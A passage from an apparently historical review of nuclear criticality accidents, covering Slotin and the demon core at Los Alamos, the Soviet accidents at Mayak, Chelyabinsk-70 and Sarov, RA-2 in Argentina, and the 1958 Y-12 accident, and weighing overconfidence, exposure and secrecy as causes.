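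Schreiber did not expect new rules alone to prevent another accident. He wanted several people to review each new assembly in advance, and any one of them to be able to veto it. He also wanted observers whose job was to stop anything that looked dangerous, and he suggested transferring people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous about the assemblies.

Two well-known warnings come from later recollection or retelling. APS News' *May 21, 1946* (2014) quotes Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, on an experiment he had watched before the Trinity test. A physicist was stacking cubes of uranium hydride on a wooden table, with a single neutron counter to warn him, and Wilson noticed that the counter had no power. When it came back on, it lit up at once. Wilson complained angrily to Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, but left for Trinity the next day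 and did not pursue the matter. He later believed that doing so might have saved two lives. The other warning is Fermi's remark that Slotin would be "dead within a year" if he kept working as he did. APS News and Wellerstein both repeat it, but neither cites a document from the time.

### Hero or reckless

APS News calls Slotin "a bit of a daredevil" who preferred to take out the spacers and use a screwdriver, and says he used his body to shield his colleagues. Schreiber's memo describes Slotin flipping the shell off at once, which supports part of the heroic account, but it does not mention deliberate shielding. Hempelmann and colleagues note that Slotin's body partly protected Graves, but Graves was already standing behind him. Slotin could not have saved anyone from the initial burst, although he probably spared them a longer exposure.

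The remark attributed to Fermi is not the only evidence that Slotin was reckless. Malenfant, who wrote his 1996 account as a modern incident report, found a "cavalier disregard" for all but the most basic safety features. He also called the laboratory's management negligent for failing to introduce proper controls after the earlier accidents. Schreiber rejected the charge of criminal negligence. Morrison, who admired Slotin, wrote five days after his death of "the usual hasty and not-much planned experiment" and "the usual slip of the hands". The word "usual" suggests that the whole group worked this way, which is consistent with nobody in the room objecting.

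Hutchinson and colleagues defend the experimenters against the charge of sloppy work by citing the pressure of a war that was killing thousands of troops a day and the difficulty of calculating criticality for such complicated shapes. This defence fits the two bursts in early 1945 better than the fatal accidents. Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's came nine months after Daghlian's. Neither man depended on a calculation, because Daghlian could tell from his counters what the brick would do, and Slotin was using shells that others had already tested.

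### The "demon core"

The sphere, once nicknamed Rufus, became known as the "demon core" after Slotin's death. According to a popular story, it exploded over Bikini Atoll in the first Crossroads test, on 1 July 1946. APS News and Smithsonian Magazine's *After WWII, Scientists Conducted Deadly Tests With an Unexploded Nuclear Bomb Core* both say it was used in the Bikini tests. Wellerstein repeated the story in 2013 but later corrected it.

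His correction rests on a letter that Norris Bradbury, by then director of Los Alamos, wrote while Slotin was still alive. Bradbury said that only two cores would go to the Pacific for the time being and that this one, "still a little hot", would be kept for the last test, if needed. The government then cancelled that test. Glenn McDuff, a retired Los Alamos scientist who was researching the first eight cores, told Wellerstein that the laboratory had melted this one down and reused the plutonium in another core. Wellerstein's New Yorker article, *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016), dates the melting to the summer of 1946. McDuff knew of no special reason for melting it down. The core was old by the standards of the time, and the laboratory was constantly reworking its cores.

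### A quarter of a mile away

After Slotin's accident, the laboratory's deputy director suspended all assembly by hand until staff could do the experiments by remote control. A new facility in Pajarito Canyon was ready in 1947. The assemblies stood in a building called a kiva, after the ceremonial chambers of the Pueblo peoples, and the operators sat in a control room a quarter of a mile away. New rules required written procedures, a prediction of the critical point from subcritical measurements, and two independent safety devices on each assembly, either of which could stop the reaction. People could stay beside an assembly only if it would take several independent and improbable failures at once to make it critical.

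Mistakes at Los Alamos continued after the two deaths. McLaughlin and colleagues list seven excursions in critical assemblies there between 1951 and 1962. Each produced more fissions than either of the fatal accidents, but none injured anyone. In 1951 the safety system caused an excursion when it lifted one of two pieces of uranium out of a water tank so fast that the moving water swung them closer together. In 1952 two crew members miscalculated and added one disc of uranium too many to a stack. In 1957 a burst in Godiva, a bare uranium assembly, produced about 40 times as many fissions as Slotin's accident and tore the uranium parts from their frame.

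The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents* (1971) describes another excursion, in 1967. Staff changed the middle of a model reactor core all at once, without the usual measurements between steps, because an earlier model had led them to expect little effect. The change was worth about $10 of reactivity, but again nobody received a significant dose.

Distance protected the operators even if they misjudged the assembly. Radiation at 400 metres is about 160,000 times weaker than at one metre because of distance alone, and the air and any walls absorb some of what remains. The facility's designers allowed for a much worse accident than any that happened there. Geer, Koontz and colleagues concluded in *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility* that distance, with extra shielding in some cases, would protect staff from an accident of 10¹⁹ fissions, more than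 3,000 times as many as in Slotin's.

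## Later accidents among expert experimenters: Mayak, Chelyabinsk-70 and Sarov

By the 1950s, American and Soviet laboratories did most critical measurements by remote control or from behind shielding. But people still put many assemblies together and took them apart by hand, relying on the material being well below critical. Specialists died doing this work at Mayak in 1958, at Chelyabinsk-70 in 1968 and at Sarov in 1997.

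### Mayak, 2 January 1958

After a fatal accident in April 1957, the Mayak plant set up a small laboratory to measure how much uranium solution its vessels could hold before becoming critical. A single team ran the experiments. During measurements, its members sat at a control panel a few metres from the vessel, behind a tank of water half a metre thick.

The laboratory had been open for two months when the team returned from the New Year holiday and began work with a new vessel, a thin-walled steel cylinder 75 centimetres across. It was bolted to a stand well away from the walls, so that little would reflect neutrons back into it. The team added a solution of highly enriched uranium in measured amounts, monitored the neutron count and finished the experiment without trouble.

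The written procedure then called for draining all the solution through a line into six-litre bottles of favourable geometry, which was slow. McLaughlin and colleagues write that the experimenters filled some of the bottles, judged the remaining solution to be far below critical, and decided to pour it out by hand. They removed the neutron source and unbolted the vessel, and three of them lifted it and began to move it. They saw a flash, and solution shot up to the ceiling. Vargo (1999), in *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia*, says that the three were tipping the vessel to drain it.

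The team was probably right that the solution was safe while the vessel stood on its stand, but that safety depended on the liquid staying shallow. In a vessel this wide, a tilt of ten degrees adds more than six centimetres of depth at the lower edge. The three people pressed around the thin steel wall also reflected neutrons back into the liquid, as did the concrete floor once the vessel was closer to it. Together these changes took the solution past prompt critical. The team had removed the neutron source, and the shortage of stray neutrons probably made the burst larger.

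Each of the three received about 6,000 rad and died within six days. A fourth experimenter, standing two and a half metres away, received about 600 rad. She survived acute radiation sickness but developed cataracts and lost her sight some years later. Mayak dismantled the equipment and ended the experiments.

An accident at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in February 1956 shows how sensitive such layers are. The tank was almost the same width, and its solution was just short of critical at a depth of 13 centimetres. One millimetre of depth separated critical from prompt critical. McLaughlin and colleagues add that in a tank 50 centimetres across, the solution would have been critical at a depth only 12 millimetres greater, which takes about 28 litres instead of 59. Gathering a shallow layer into a narrower shape can therefore more than halve the amount needed. The figures for Mayak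 would have been somewhat different, because its solution had about a fifth less uranium-235 per litre.

At Oak Ridge, a cadmium sheet dropped to stop the reaction apparently set off waves that briefly heaped up the liquid. The burst produced 1.6 × 10¹⁷ fissions, nearly as many as the 2 × 10¹⁷ at Mayak. But the Oak Ridge team worked by remote control, and nobody received more than 0.6 rem.

McLaughlin and colleagues call the Mayak team knowledgeable, but list among the causes of the accident a lack of awareness of how much a change of shape can affect a shallow solution. The team's previous experiments had been on smaller vessels. Although its members were specialists in criticality, they seem not to have known about this effect, or not to have thought of it, when they picked up the vessel.

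### Chelyabinsk-70, 5 April 1968

Chelyabinsk-70, now called Snezhinsk, was one of the Soviet Union's two nuclear weapons laboratories. One Friday, two of its specialists stayed after working hours to build their second assembly of the day. Both had theatre tickets for that night. The senior specialist had been qualified to handle fissile material for ten years and the junior for six.

The core was a hollow ball of highly enriched uranium weighing 47.7 kilograms. A thick reflector of natural uranium, made in two halves, fitted around it. A lift raised the lower half towards the core. An overhead hoist, which operators could not work from the control room, lowered the 308-kilogram upper half.

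The specialists had built the same assembly earlier that day with the cavity in the core empty. That evening they filled the cavity with a ball of polyethylene, a plastic that acts as a moderator because it is rich in hydrogen. The senior specialist expected this to have little effect.

The procedure also required them to leave a 100-millimetre gap between the core and the lower half of the reflector. They left the lower half where it had been after the daytime assembly, only 30 millimetres from the core. The investigators called this the primary cause of the accident.

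The senior specialist worked the hoist from 1.7 metres away. The junior specialist stood half a metre from the centre of the assembly, guiding the upper half of the reflector down with both hands. Just before the upper half touched the core, the assembly went past prompt critical. The upper half was descending at about ten centimetres a second, which added roughly $40 of reactivity each second. At that rate, the assembly goes from critical to prompt critical in a fortieth of a second, as the upper half moves 2.5 millimetres. The emergency system then dropped the lower half of the reflector and ended the reaction, after about 6 × 10¹⁶ fissions.

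Both specialists stayed conscious, reported the accident and called an ambulance. The senior specialist estimated their doses and wrote in the log, "The polyethylene contribution exceeded the expected magnitude." The junior specialist, who had received 2,000 to 4,000 rem, died three days later. The senior specialist had received 500 to 1,000 rem and lived for 54 days.

The rules required a third specialist in the control room and a health physicist at the assembly, but the control room was empty and nobody had told the health physicist about the evening's work. The specialists had also switched off the instrument meant to warn them of a rapid rise in neutron multiplication, and left it off. Even with the instrument on, the warning might have come too late because the hoist moved so fast. If reactivity rose steadily at $40 a second, the assembly was still $8 below critical a fifth of a second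 before it reached criticality, and a person takes about that long to react.

The laboratory had a rule that covered the mistake about the polyethylene: "Every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical." The senior specialist, who wrote the evening's procedure, disregarded it. The investigators attributed the deaths to overconfidence and haste, and also blamed managers and health physics staff for insufficient control.

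### Sarov, 17 June 1997

Sarov, known in Soviet times as Arzamas-16, was the other weapons laboratory. A. N. Zakharov, aged 41, had carried out several hundred criticality experiments there, according to the IAEA's *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (2001). He was rebuilding an assembly that colleagues had used successfully in 1972. It consisted of a ball of highly enriched uranium, 167 millimetres across, inside a copper reflector.

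Zakharov took the dimensions from the 1972 logbook. The logbook gave the copper's outer diameter as 205 millimetres, but he wrote down 265. The largest copper shells available were 258 millimetres across, so he used those. The copper in the lower half was therefore about 45 millimetres thick instead of 19.

The wrong figure had already appeared in a list of old experiments that Sarov sent to Los Alamos in mid-May for an international handbook. Zakharov was one of the list's eight authors. *Evaluation of the 17 June 1997 Criticality Accident at Arzamas-16* (Klein, 1998) reprints the list. The entry that matches this assembly gives the copper's diameter as 265 millimetres and a neutron multiplication of 131 with the two halves 2 millimetres apart, which corresponds to a k of about 0.992. Klein, who worked at Los Alamos, calculated that a closed assembly with that much copper would have a k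 of about 1.095. The gap is too small to account for the difference, so a routine calculation would have exposed the mistake. On 11 June Los Alamos picked this entry as one of seven for the handbook.

Six days later Zakharov was working alone in the experimental hall, with an engineer and a health physicist in the control room. The rules required a supervisor in the hall, and he had not completed the paperwork. Zakharov had built the lower half of the assembly, with a neutron source at its centre, and was about to put on the first upper shell, a copper bowl 8 millimetres thick. It slipped from his rubber-gloved hand and fell onto the assembly, which went past prompt critical.

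The assembly would have become supercritical even if Zakharov had set the upper shell down gently. Klein calculated that with 265 millimetres of copper below, any upper shell wider than about 174.5 millimetres would take the closed assembly past prompt critical, and this one was 183 millimetres wide. A slower approach might have given Zakharov some warning, because a loudspeaker in the hall normally turned the neutron count into clicks. But Klein cites the Russian atomic energy minister as saying that the audible monitor had not worked properly. Klein relied on press reports and second-hand accounts and got some details wrong, such as thinking that Zakharov had left out the neutron source.

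The automatic safety system dropped the table under the lower half, as designed. This normally separates the lower half from an upper half on a fixed stand. But the copper bowl was lying on the lower half and went down with it, so the reaction continued.

Zakharov left the hall, closed the door and told his colleagues that he thought his dose would be fatal. The badge on his chest showed about 4,500 rad of neutrons and 350 of gamma rays. His average whole-body neutron dose was about 1,400 rad, and his hands, a few centimetres from the metal, received about 170,000. He died 66 hours after the accident.

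After the first burst the assembly settled at a steady power of about 480 watts and stayed there for six and a half days, producing about 10¹⁹ fissions in all. Radiation kept everyone out of the hall, and the normal controls could not stop the reaction because the table was already at its lowest point. Specialists considered explosives, chemicals and cutting torches, then used a robot to hang a suction cup from the overhead crane and lowered it onto the copper. The neutron output rose about fourfold during this work. Early on 24 June the cup took hold, they rearranged the parts, and the reaction stopped.

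The IAEA reports that people considered the rules and engineering controls at Sarov adequate before the accident. It concludes that such measures are not enough alone, and recommends automating this kind of work where possible, since no organisation can be certain its staff will follow procedures.

### RA-2, 23 September 1983

RA-2 was a research reactor near Buenos Aires, rated at a tenth of a watt and used to test arrangements of fuel. An operator with 14 years' experience was rearranging the core alone on a Friday afternoon. The procedure required him to drain all the water first, but he had not. He had also left two fuel elements beside the graphite reflector instead of removing them from the tank. He then inserted one fuel element without its cadmium plates. The reactor apparently became critical as he was inserting another the same way. He received about 3,700 rad and died two days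 later.

In 1984 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, sent its licensees the Argentine atomic energy commission's findings in *Information Notice No. 83-66, Supplement 1*. The commission found that many years without an incident had led to "an excessive degree of confidence" about minor operations. It also found faults in the installation, the procedures, and the way managers approved and supervised experiments.

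### Confidence or exposure?

Overconfidence is one explanation for why so many victims were experts. McLaughlin and colleagues describe four other Soviet accidents in which experienced staff misjudged an assembly or ignored the rules for handling it:

| Accident | What went wrong | Where people were | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov, April 1953 | A lone operator fitted stops 5 mm thick instead of 10 mm, so two halves of an assembly came too close | Control room | 1.6 rad, on entering the hall later |
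| Sarov, March 1963 | The facility chief and an engineer adjusted a machine with a plutonium assembly still in it | Beside the assembly | About 550 rem |
| Kurchatov Institute, Moscow, February 1971 | A supervisor started pumping water into a core, thinking it was far from critical | Beside the tank | About 1,500 rem to the feet |
| Kurchatov Institute, May 1971 | A supervisor ordered a fast drain, and the support sagged and let the fuel rods spread apart | Beside the tank | About 6,000 rem |

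In the February 1971 accident, a good measurement misled an expert. The supervisor knew that replacing an iron reflector with beryllium had raised reactivity by only 0.8% in one core, and assumed the change would be small in the next core too, but it was about 10%. The experts at Mayak and Chelyabinsk-70 had also just worked with an arrangement very similar to the one that killed them, and they trusted the earlier result after changing the shape, the reflector or the moderator. A beginner with no such result might have been more inclined to measure again.

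The 1997 Sarov accident fits this explanation less well. Zakharov built the assembly to a number he had miscopied, which a beginner could also have done, rather than misjudging a margin by eye. His experience may have mattered by making him confident enough to work alone with figures that nobody had checked.

Experts may also have had more accidents because they did more of the dangerous work. Suppose each assembly by hand carries a one in 1,000 chance of an accident, whoever does it. Someone who does 20 assemblies then has a 2% chance of an accident, and someone who does 500 has a 39% chance. Even if experience halved the risk of each assembly, the second person's chance would still be 22%, so most victims would be experienced even though experience made the work safer.

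The victims' belief that they were safe is also weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. Once laboratories put measurements behind shielding, people approached an assembly only when they believed it was subcritical, so any accident that killed them had to involve a mistaken belief about the margin, whether the cause was overconfidence, a copying error or bad luck. Only eight of the 38 accidents in experiments and research reactors killed anyone, and in all eight the victims were close to the assembly.

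Time spent near criticality is also too crude a measure of risk. Experimenters behind a wall could keep an assembly at k = 1 for hours with little danger to themselves, while five minutes of emptying a tank by hand could kill them. The relevant figures are how often people handled fissile material at close range, and how often they did so after changing something they had not measured.

McLaughlin and colleagues list the date, place, material, shape, damage and number of fissions for each of the 38 accidents, but not the hours worked or operations completed. They give a rough count of operations only for Lady Godiva, the bare uranium assembly at Los Alamos, which produced well over 1,000 controlled bursts and two accidental ones. Both accidents happened while staff were preparing for a planned burst. This suggests a rate of at most about two accidents per thousand bursts for one remotely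 operated machine, but it does not show whether experienced operators were more or less likely to make mistakes.

To tell whether overconfidence or greater exposure explains why so many victims were experts, researchers would need to know how many hand assemblies, fuel changes and drainings each person had done, including the uneventful ones. An accident rate that rose with experience for the same task would point to overconfidence, while greater exposure would be enough to explain the pattern if the rate stayed level or fell. Records of how often people skipped steps without consequences would also help. Klein reports that a camera was apparently working in the Sarov hall in 1997, but he did not know whether anyone had recorded the pictures.

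Researchers could also compare experts' predictions with what they then measured. After 1946, Los Alamos required experimenters to predict the critical point, so its old logbooks may show whether experienced staff made smaller errors than newcomers, and whether they took more or fewer measurements before relying on their estimates.

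## Mayak, 1953 to 1968: repeated plant accidents under secrecy

Besides the fatal experiment of January 1958, Mayak had six criticality accidents in its production lines between March 1953 and December 1968. Each time, a vessel held more uranium or plutonium than the operators believed. Outsiders learned about these accidents only in the 1990s, which raises the question of whether secrecy helps explain why they kept happening.

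### A plant built in a hurry

Mayak, in the southern Urals, was the Soviet Union's first plutonium factory. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *The USSR nuclear arms race* describes the weapons programme it belonged to as a hasty government effort to catch up with the United States. The first reactor started in June 1948 and the first weapons-grade plutonium was produced in February 1949, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of local residents. The workers lived in a closed city nearby. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* reports that their average dose from external radiation was 20 rad a year or more until 1953. Some had not chosen the job, including Valsky (2005), who recalls in *One Hundred Months in Chelyabinsk-40*, a Russian memoir, that he arrived on a state assignment after university in February 1953,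 a month before the first accident.

Mayak's chemists purified plutonium and highly enriched uranium as solutions, often in vessels 35 to 50 centimetres across. Vessels this wide suited the amounts the plant had to process, but their safety depended on mass limits. The plant ran four six-hour shifts a day, so operators filling a vessel often had to trust an earlier shift's log.

### 15 March 1953: five missing litres

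One building stored plutonium solution between processing steps in 15 steel vessels, each 40 centimetres across and 32 centimetres high. Seven stood in a concrete cell. When these proved too few, the plant put eight more in the corridor outside. The rules limited each vessel to 500 grams of plutonium and required vessels 2, 4 and 6 in the cell to stay empty to keep the full ones apart. A staff physicist worked on criticality safety part time. The operators had no training in it, and the building had no criticality alarm.

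The log for Sunday 15 March shows that staff were already ignoring both rules. Vessels 2 and 4 were in use, and vessels 1, 3 and 4 each held more than 500 grams. Two deliveries of solution were due, so the shift planned to make room by emptying vessels 2 and 4 into corridor vessel 18, which the log listed as empty.

| Contents of vessel 18 | Litres | Plutonium (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| From vessel 2 | 10 | 58 |
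| From vessel 4 | 16 | 566 |
| Total expected from the log | 26 | 624 |
| Unrecorded transfer from vessel 1 | 5 | 224 |
| Actual total | 31 | 848 |

McLaughlin and colleagues give the actual total as 842 grams in one place, but the amounts add up to 848, the figure they use elsewhere. After the accident, investigators worked out from experiments and calculations that vessel 18 would become critical with about 825 grams in 30 litres. The planned transfer broke the mass limit but would have stayed well below that amount. A correct calculation beforehand would have started from 624 grams and shown that the plan was safe. The investigators never found out who had moved the extra five litres, or when.

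The operator beside vessel 18 had just disconnected the hose when he saw foam and gas coming out. He put his hands on the vessel and found it hot. He and a colleague in the cell reconnected the hose and sent the solution back to vessel 4. It did not become critical again there because some of it had escaped into a glass trap on the vacuum line. They diluted the solution, divided it between two other vessels and told nobody. Then they went back to work and took a delivery of 614 grams into vessel 5, again exceeding the limit.

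The plant began to investigate only after the first operator fell ill two days later. He had received about 1,000 rad. Surgeons amputated both his legs, and he lived for another 35 years. His colleague received about 100 rad.

### 21 April 1957: a crust of uranium

The second accident happened four years after the first, in a building that processed highly enriched uranium. The operators there still had no criticality training and no alarm. They purified uranium by adding oxalic acid to turn the dissolved uranium into a solid, then sucking the mixture through a cloth filter. The solid stayed on the cloth, and the liquid ran into a 100-litre receiving vessel 45 centimetres across.

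This liquid was supposed to contain very little uranium. But if the mixture was too warm or too acidic, more uranium stayed dissolved and passed through the cloth. This uranium turned solid as the liquid cooled and slowly formed a thin, hard crust inside the receiving vessel. The operators had no thermometer in the mixture and no convenient way to look into the vessel.

The rules limited each batch to 800 grams of uranium. Operators also compared the uranium going in with the uranium coming out, and had to clean the vessels if the two differed by more than 5%. Nobody added up the smaller differences. A full batch could leave 40 grams behind without triggering a cleaning, so 85 such batches could leave 3.4 kilograms, the amount investigators found in the receiving vessel. Of that, 3.06 kilograms was uranium-235.

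The plant also cleaned the vessels on a schedule. Two months before the accident, it had replaced mechanical cleaning with a simple acid rinse to reduce contamination of workers and lost production time. McLaughlin and colleagues consider this change a likely major cause. They also write that the operator followed the procedures and broke none of the criticality rules.

On 21 April the operator saw the filter cloth bulge and some of the solid burst out with a rush of gas. The operator scooped the solid back into the filter by hand and felt ill within seconds. Nobody in the room understood what had happened until 15 to 20 minutes later, when a radiation controller measured intense gamma rays coming from the receiving vessel and ordered everyone out. The operator died, and five other people developed radiation sickness after doses of roughly 300 rad or more. The plant reassembled the line with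 almost the same equipment and restarted it within days, adding a radiation meter, new instructions and more training.

### Accidents with an alarm, 1960 to 1965

By December 1960 Mayak had a criticality alarm in a building where staff recovered plutonium from waste. The line used several wide vessels in turn, and its safety depended entirely on a 400-gram limit on plutonium in the first. Over three days, four deliveries brought that vessel to 216, 371, 660 and 682 grams. A shift production engineer then falsified the log to show 400 grams. After the plutonium moved to the next vessel, the same engineer broke the rules again by adding another 115 grams.

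On the evening of 5 December, an operator working alone began drawing this solution into a 40-litre holding vessel. When a radiation detector began sounding on and off, he went to tell the shift supervisor and left the transfer running. The whole alarm system went off shortly after he left the room. The reaction rose and fell for almost two hours, until three operators ran in for about ten seconds and changed the valves to let five litres flow out of the vessel. Nobody received more than about 2 rem.

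Even an honest log would have understated the plutonium in the line. Staff later recovered about 1,003 grams from it, but the deliveries investigators reconstructed totaled less than 800 grams. Vargo reports that errors in the plutonium figures there sometimes reached 100%, when the rules allowed 20%, and that corrections were often unsigned.

In September 1962, staff were dissolving residues from metal casting. They could not measure the plutonium in each can, so they assumed the historical average of 1%. One rich batch contained 318 grams, of which only 11 grams came out in solution. Operators should have stopped to find the rest, but they loaded another 352 grams. The vessel eventually held 1,324 grams, about three times the limit, and had three excursions. Nobody received a significant dose, possibly because the operators were on a break.

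In December 1965 an operator telephoned the laboratory for the uranium content of residue batch 1726, which was 44%. The laboratory gave the figure for batch 1826, which was 0.32%. The operator then loaded about 2.2 kilograms of uranium into a vessel with a limit of 0.3 kilograms. After eleven excursions, an engineer stopped the reaction in about 20 seconds by dropping in a ball of cadmium foil. No one received more than 0.3 rem. Mayak replaced most of this equipment with vessels of favourable geometry over the next few years.

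### 10 December 1968: the shift supervisor goes back

In 1968 a small research team at Mayak was testing organic solvents that draw plutonium out of water. Changes to the pipes had let some solvent reach a large basement tank meant only for very weak solutions in water. The solvent floated there and collected plutonium.

On the evening of 10 December a sample from the tank showed 0.6 grams of plutonium per litre. For 800 litres, that meant 480 grams, 80 more than the limit. The shift supervisor followed the rules and ordered two more samples. Both contained a layer of solvent, and he had it poured off before the samples went to the laboratory. But most of the plutonium was in the solvent, at about 55 grams per litre.

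Before the results came back, he decided to remove the solvent from the tank because the downstream equipment could not handle it. Two operators sucked it through rubber hoses into a 20-litre glass bottle and emptied the bottle into a 60-litre steel vessel. The rules prohibited both improvised equipment of this kind and such a wide vessel. The liquid was dark brown, a sign of high plutonium content. One operator was pouring in the second bottleful when he saw a flash and felt a pulse of heat. The steel vessel had received about 1.6 kilograms of plutonium, mostly from a tank that was supposed to contain less than half a kilogram.

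The alarm sounded at 22.35 and everyone left for an underground tunnel. A second, weaker excursion occurred at 23.50, when nobody was in the room. The shift supervisor insisted on going back. The radiation control supervisor first refused, then went with him, but forbade him to go any further when the gamma readings rose. The shift supervisor tricked his colleague into leaving the area and entered the room alone.

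Nobody saw what he did there. Solution on the floor suggests that he tried to move the vessel or pour its contents into a drain. Whatever he did caused a third excursion, larger than the others, and he came back covered in plutonium solution. He received about 2,450 rem and died about a month later. The operator received about 700 rem and lost both legs and a hand, but was still alive 31 years later.

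### How the accidents became public

A different disaster at Mayak shows how closely the authorities guarded such information. In September 1957 a chemical explosion in a radioactive waste tank contaminated a large area beyond the plant. The Western public learned of it only in 1976, from the émigré scientist Zhores Medvedev. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the CIA had a clear picture of it by 1960, but its documents stayed secret for a long time because releasing them could have damaged the new nuclear industry or prompted questions about Hanford, the American plutonium site. In June 1978, Shea was still sending the American nuclear regulator's commissioners whatever unclassified information he could find (*Information on Nuclear Accident in U.S.S.R. in Late 1950's*, 1978).

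News of the criticality accidents took longer to come out. William Stratton alone wrote the first edition of the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, in 1967. It described 34 accidents, none of them Soviet, and a 1989 revision still included no Soviet accidents. American and Russian specialists began exchanging information in the early 1990s. In August 1997 the Russian physicist V. V. Frolov described his country's accidents at a training course, and in 1999 Vargo published an account based on notes from the course. The 2000 edition of the review, which Frolov co-wrote, added 19 Russian accidents.

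For that edition, the American authors questioned Russian colleagues late into the evening at Los Alamos. Gennadiy Starodubtsev of Mayak returned for a second, four-hour session because he wanted the account of his plant's accidents to be accurate. Some of the differences from Vargo's version are large. Vargo thought the operator in the 1953 accident should have died within a week. He also gave the safe limit in the 1965 accident as 2 kilograms, which would make the overload about 10%. McLaughlin and colleagues give a much lower limit, which would mean the operator had loaded more than seven times the permitted amount.

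Vargo warned that his list might be incomplete. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, a 2026 study of 22,377 Mayak workers, excluded 43 people who had developed acute radiation sickness after sudden exposure to gamma rays and neutrons. Vargo's table lists only 14 cases of acute radiation effects at Mayak, so the known criticality accidents in the plant account for only part of the harm. The other 29 workers may have been hurt in unrecorded accidents of the same kind or in reactor accidents, which neither list covers.

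### Did secrecy cause the repetition?

The United States published accounts of its accidents to discourage others. If secrecy was the main reason for Mayak's repeated accidents, American plants should have had far fewer. The list in McLaughlin and colleagues gives these numbers of process accidents:

| Period | Soviet and Russian plants | American plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1957 | 2 | 0 |
| 1958–1964 | 6 | 6 |
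| 1965–1999 | 5 | 1 |

American and Soviet plants had the same number of accidents between 1958 and 1964, when both countries were rapidly expanding production. The gap after 1964 fits the idea that openness helped American plants learn faster, but Soviet plants may also have had more wide vessels left to replace. Nobody has published how much solution each country processed or how many hours its staff worked, so these counts can't be converted into accident rates.

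McLaughlin and colleagues compared masses, concentrations and vessel shapes and found no systematic differences between accidents in different countries. This suggests that chain reactions started under similar conditions everywhere, but it has little bearing on whether workers could report mistakes or learn from them.

Accidents involving organic solvent give a more direct test. In December 1958 a worker at Los Alamos died when a stirrer disturbed a plutonium-rich layer of solvent floating in a tank of much weaker solution. The laboratory published an account of the accident. Solvent also collected unnoticed before the accidents at Tomsk-7, a Soviet plant in Siberia, in 1963, at Mayak in 1968 and at Windscale in Britain in 1970. British staff could have read about the Los Alamos case, so publication was not enough to prevent a similar accident. Mayak's specialists could also have read American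 publications despite Soviet secrecy, although it is unclear whether they did. Soviet secrecy did keep the United States from learning from Mayak's accidents in 1953 and 1957 before its own series of accidents began in 1958.

Accident reports may also not have reached other Soviet plants. The Tomsk-7 accident came five years before Mayak's, yet Mayak's staff did not recognise solvent as a danger. But alarm detectors at both sites were set to trip at the same level, 110 milliroentgens an hour, which suggests that the plants shared some safety practice.

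Mayak's mass limits were cautious, so its shortage of critical-mass measurements does not explain these six accidents. In 1953 the limit was about 60% of the amount needed for criticality, and in 1965 the operator exceeded the limit sevenfold before the vessel became critical. Better data would have made the limits more accurate, but staff would still not have known how much material was in the vessels.

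Mayak's 1953 accident had already shown, without any foreign reports, that its operators could not recognise a criticality accident. Yet the plant still had no alarm in that part of its works in 1957, or in the building where the experimenters died in January 1958. In June 1958, an alarm and a prompt evacuation saved at least one life at Oak Ridge. Once Mayak had alarms, it had three accidents in a row without a serious injury. The site could therefore learn from its own accidents while keeping them secret, but it did so slowly. Outside scrutiny might have sped this up, although no published evidence settles the question.

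### Reporting upward

Workers hiding mistakes from their managers is a separate problem from hiding accidents from foreigners, and it contributed directly to at least one accident. In 1960, an engineer's false entry concealed an overloaded vessel from the next shifts. The same kind of concealment could have happened in a plant that published everything.

The evidence that staff acted out of fear of punishment is circumstantial. The two operators in 1953 had seen solution come close to boiling in a building where staff were breaking two safety rules, so a report would have exposed those violations. But McLaughlin and colleagues say the operators kept quiet because they did not realise what had happened and expected no harm to their health. The supervisor in 1968 had ordered a prohibited procedure, and he went back into the room before the site's managers arrived at 00.45. He may have wanted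 to hide the evidence, or to make the vessel safe before it hurt someone else. Neither Vargo nor McLaughlin and colleagues give a motive for him or for the engineer, and they mention no penalties for anyone involved in the six accidents.

Other people at Mayak did report problems. The operator in 1960 went straight to his supervisor when a single detector went off, which probably saved his life. In 1968 the radiation control supervisor informed the plant's managers after the first excursion. If Mayak's disciplinary files from these years survive, they could show whether workers who admitted mistakes fared worse than those who kept quiet.

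## Oak Ridge, Tomsk and Wood River Junction: wrong records and wrong containers

False records led people to overfill a vessel at Mayak, and similar mistakes caused accidents at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1958, at Tomsk-7 in Siberia in 1963 and 1978, and at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in 1964. The limits at these plants were strict enough to prevent criticality, but people exceeded them because they were wrong about what they were handling.

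### Y-12, 16 June 1958: uranium solution instead of water

Y-12 recovered highly enriched uranium from scrap. In June 1958 it was moving this work from old equipment in its C-1 wing to new equipment in its B-1 wing. The last stage of the new line was delayed, so B-1 was sending its uranium solution to C-1 for finishing.

C-1 stored the solution in tanks five inches (12.7 cm) wide, too narrow for it to become critical. Every month workers took the tanks apart and cleaned them so that the plant could account for its uranium. The tanks tended to leak after reassembly, so workers filled them with water to test them, then drained the water into an ordinary 55-gallon (208-litre) drum, 55 cm across.

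Two plant rules should have kept staff from using the drum, according to *Accidental Radiation Excursion at the Y-12 Plant* (1958), the investigation by the plant's operator, Union Carbide Nuclear Company. Staff were never to move process liquids from a safe container to an unsafe one, and any unsafe container for dilute liquids had to contain cadmium nitrate, a neutron absorber. Staff thought neither rule applied to a test that used only water in clean tanks. But a pipe connected the tanks to B-1, so only one valve separated the drum from concentrated uranium solution.

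That valve leaked. B-1 had restarted after the June inventory, while C-1 was still shut down. At about 1.00 on 16 June the night foreman in C-1 noticed liquid in a glass standpipe connected to the tanks and told an operator to drain it. At 5.00 he found liquid there again and traced it to a second leaking valve, which he closed. The solution from B-1 could no longer escape into the standpipe, so it backed up into the storage tanks.

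The night foreman went off duty at 7.00. Accounts conflict on whether he told his replacement about the leak, but he did not record it in the log. A third foreman, who arrived at 8.00 to oversee the leak test, knew nothing about the leak.

The test routine included three checks:

- **The log and the previous foreman.** The log correctly showed that workers had cleaned the tanks the week before, but not that liquid had entered since.
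- **The valves and level gauges.** The foreman was so sure the tanks were empty that he did not look at the gauges. He did have an operator check the valve from B-1. The operator tightened it at about 13.30, after it had been leaking for more than twelve hours.
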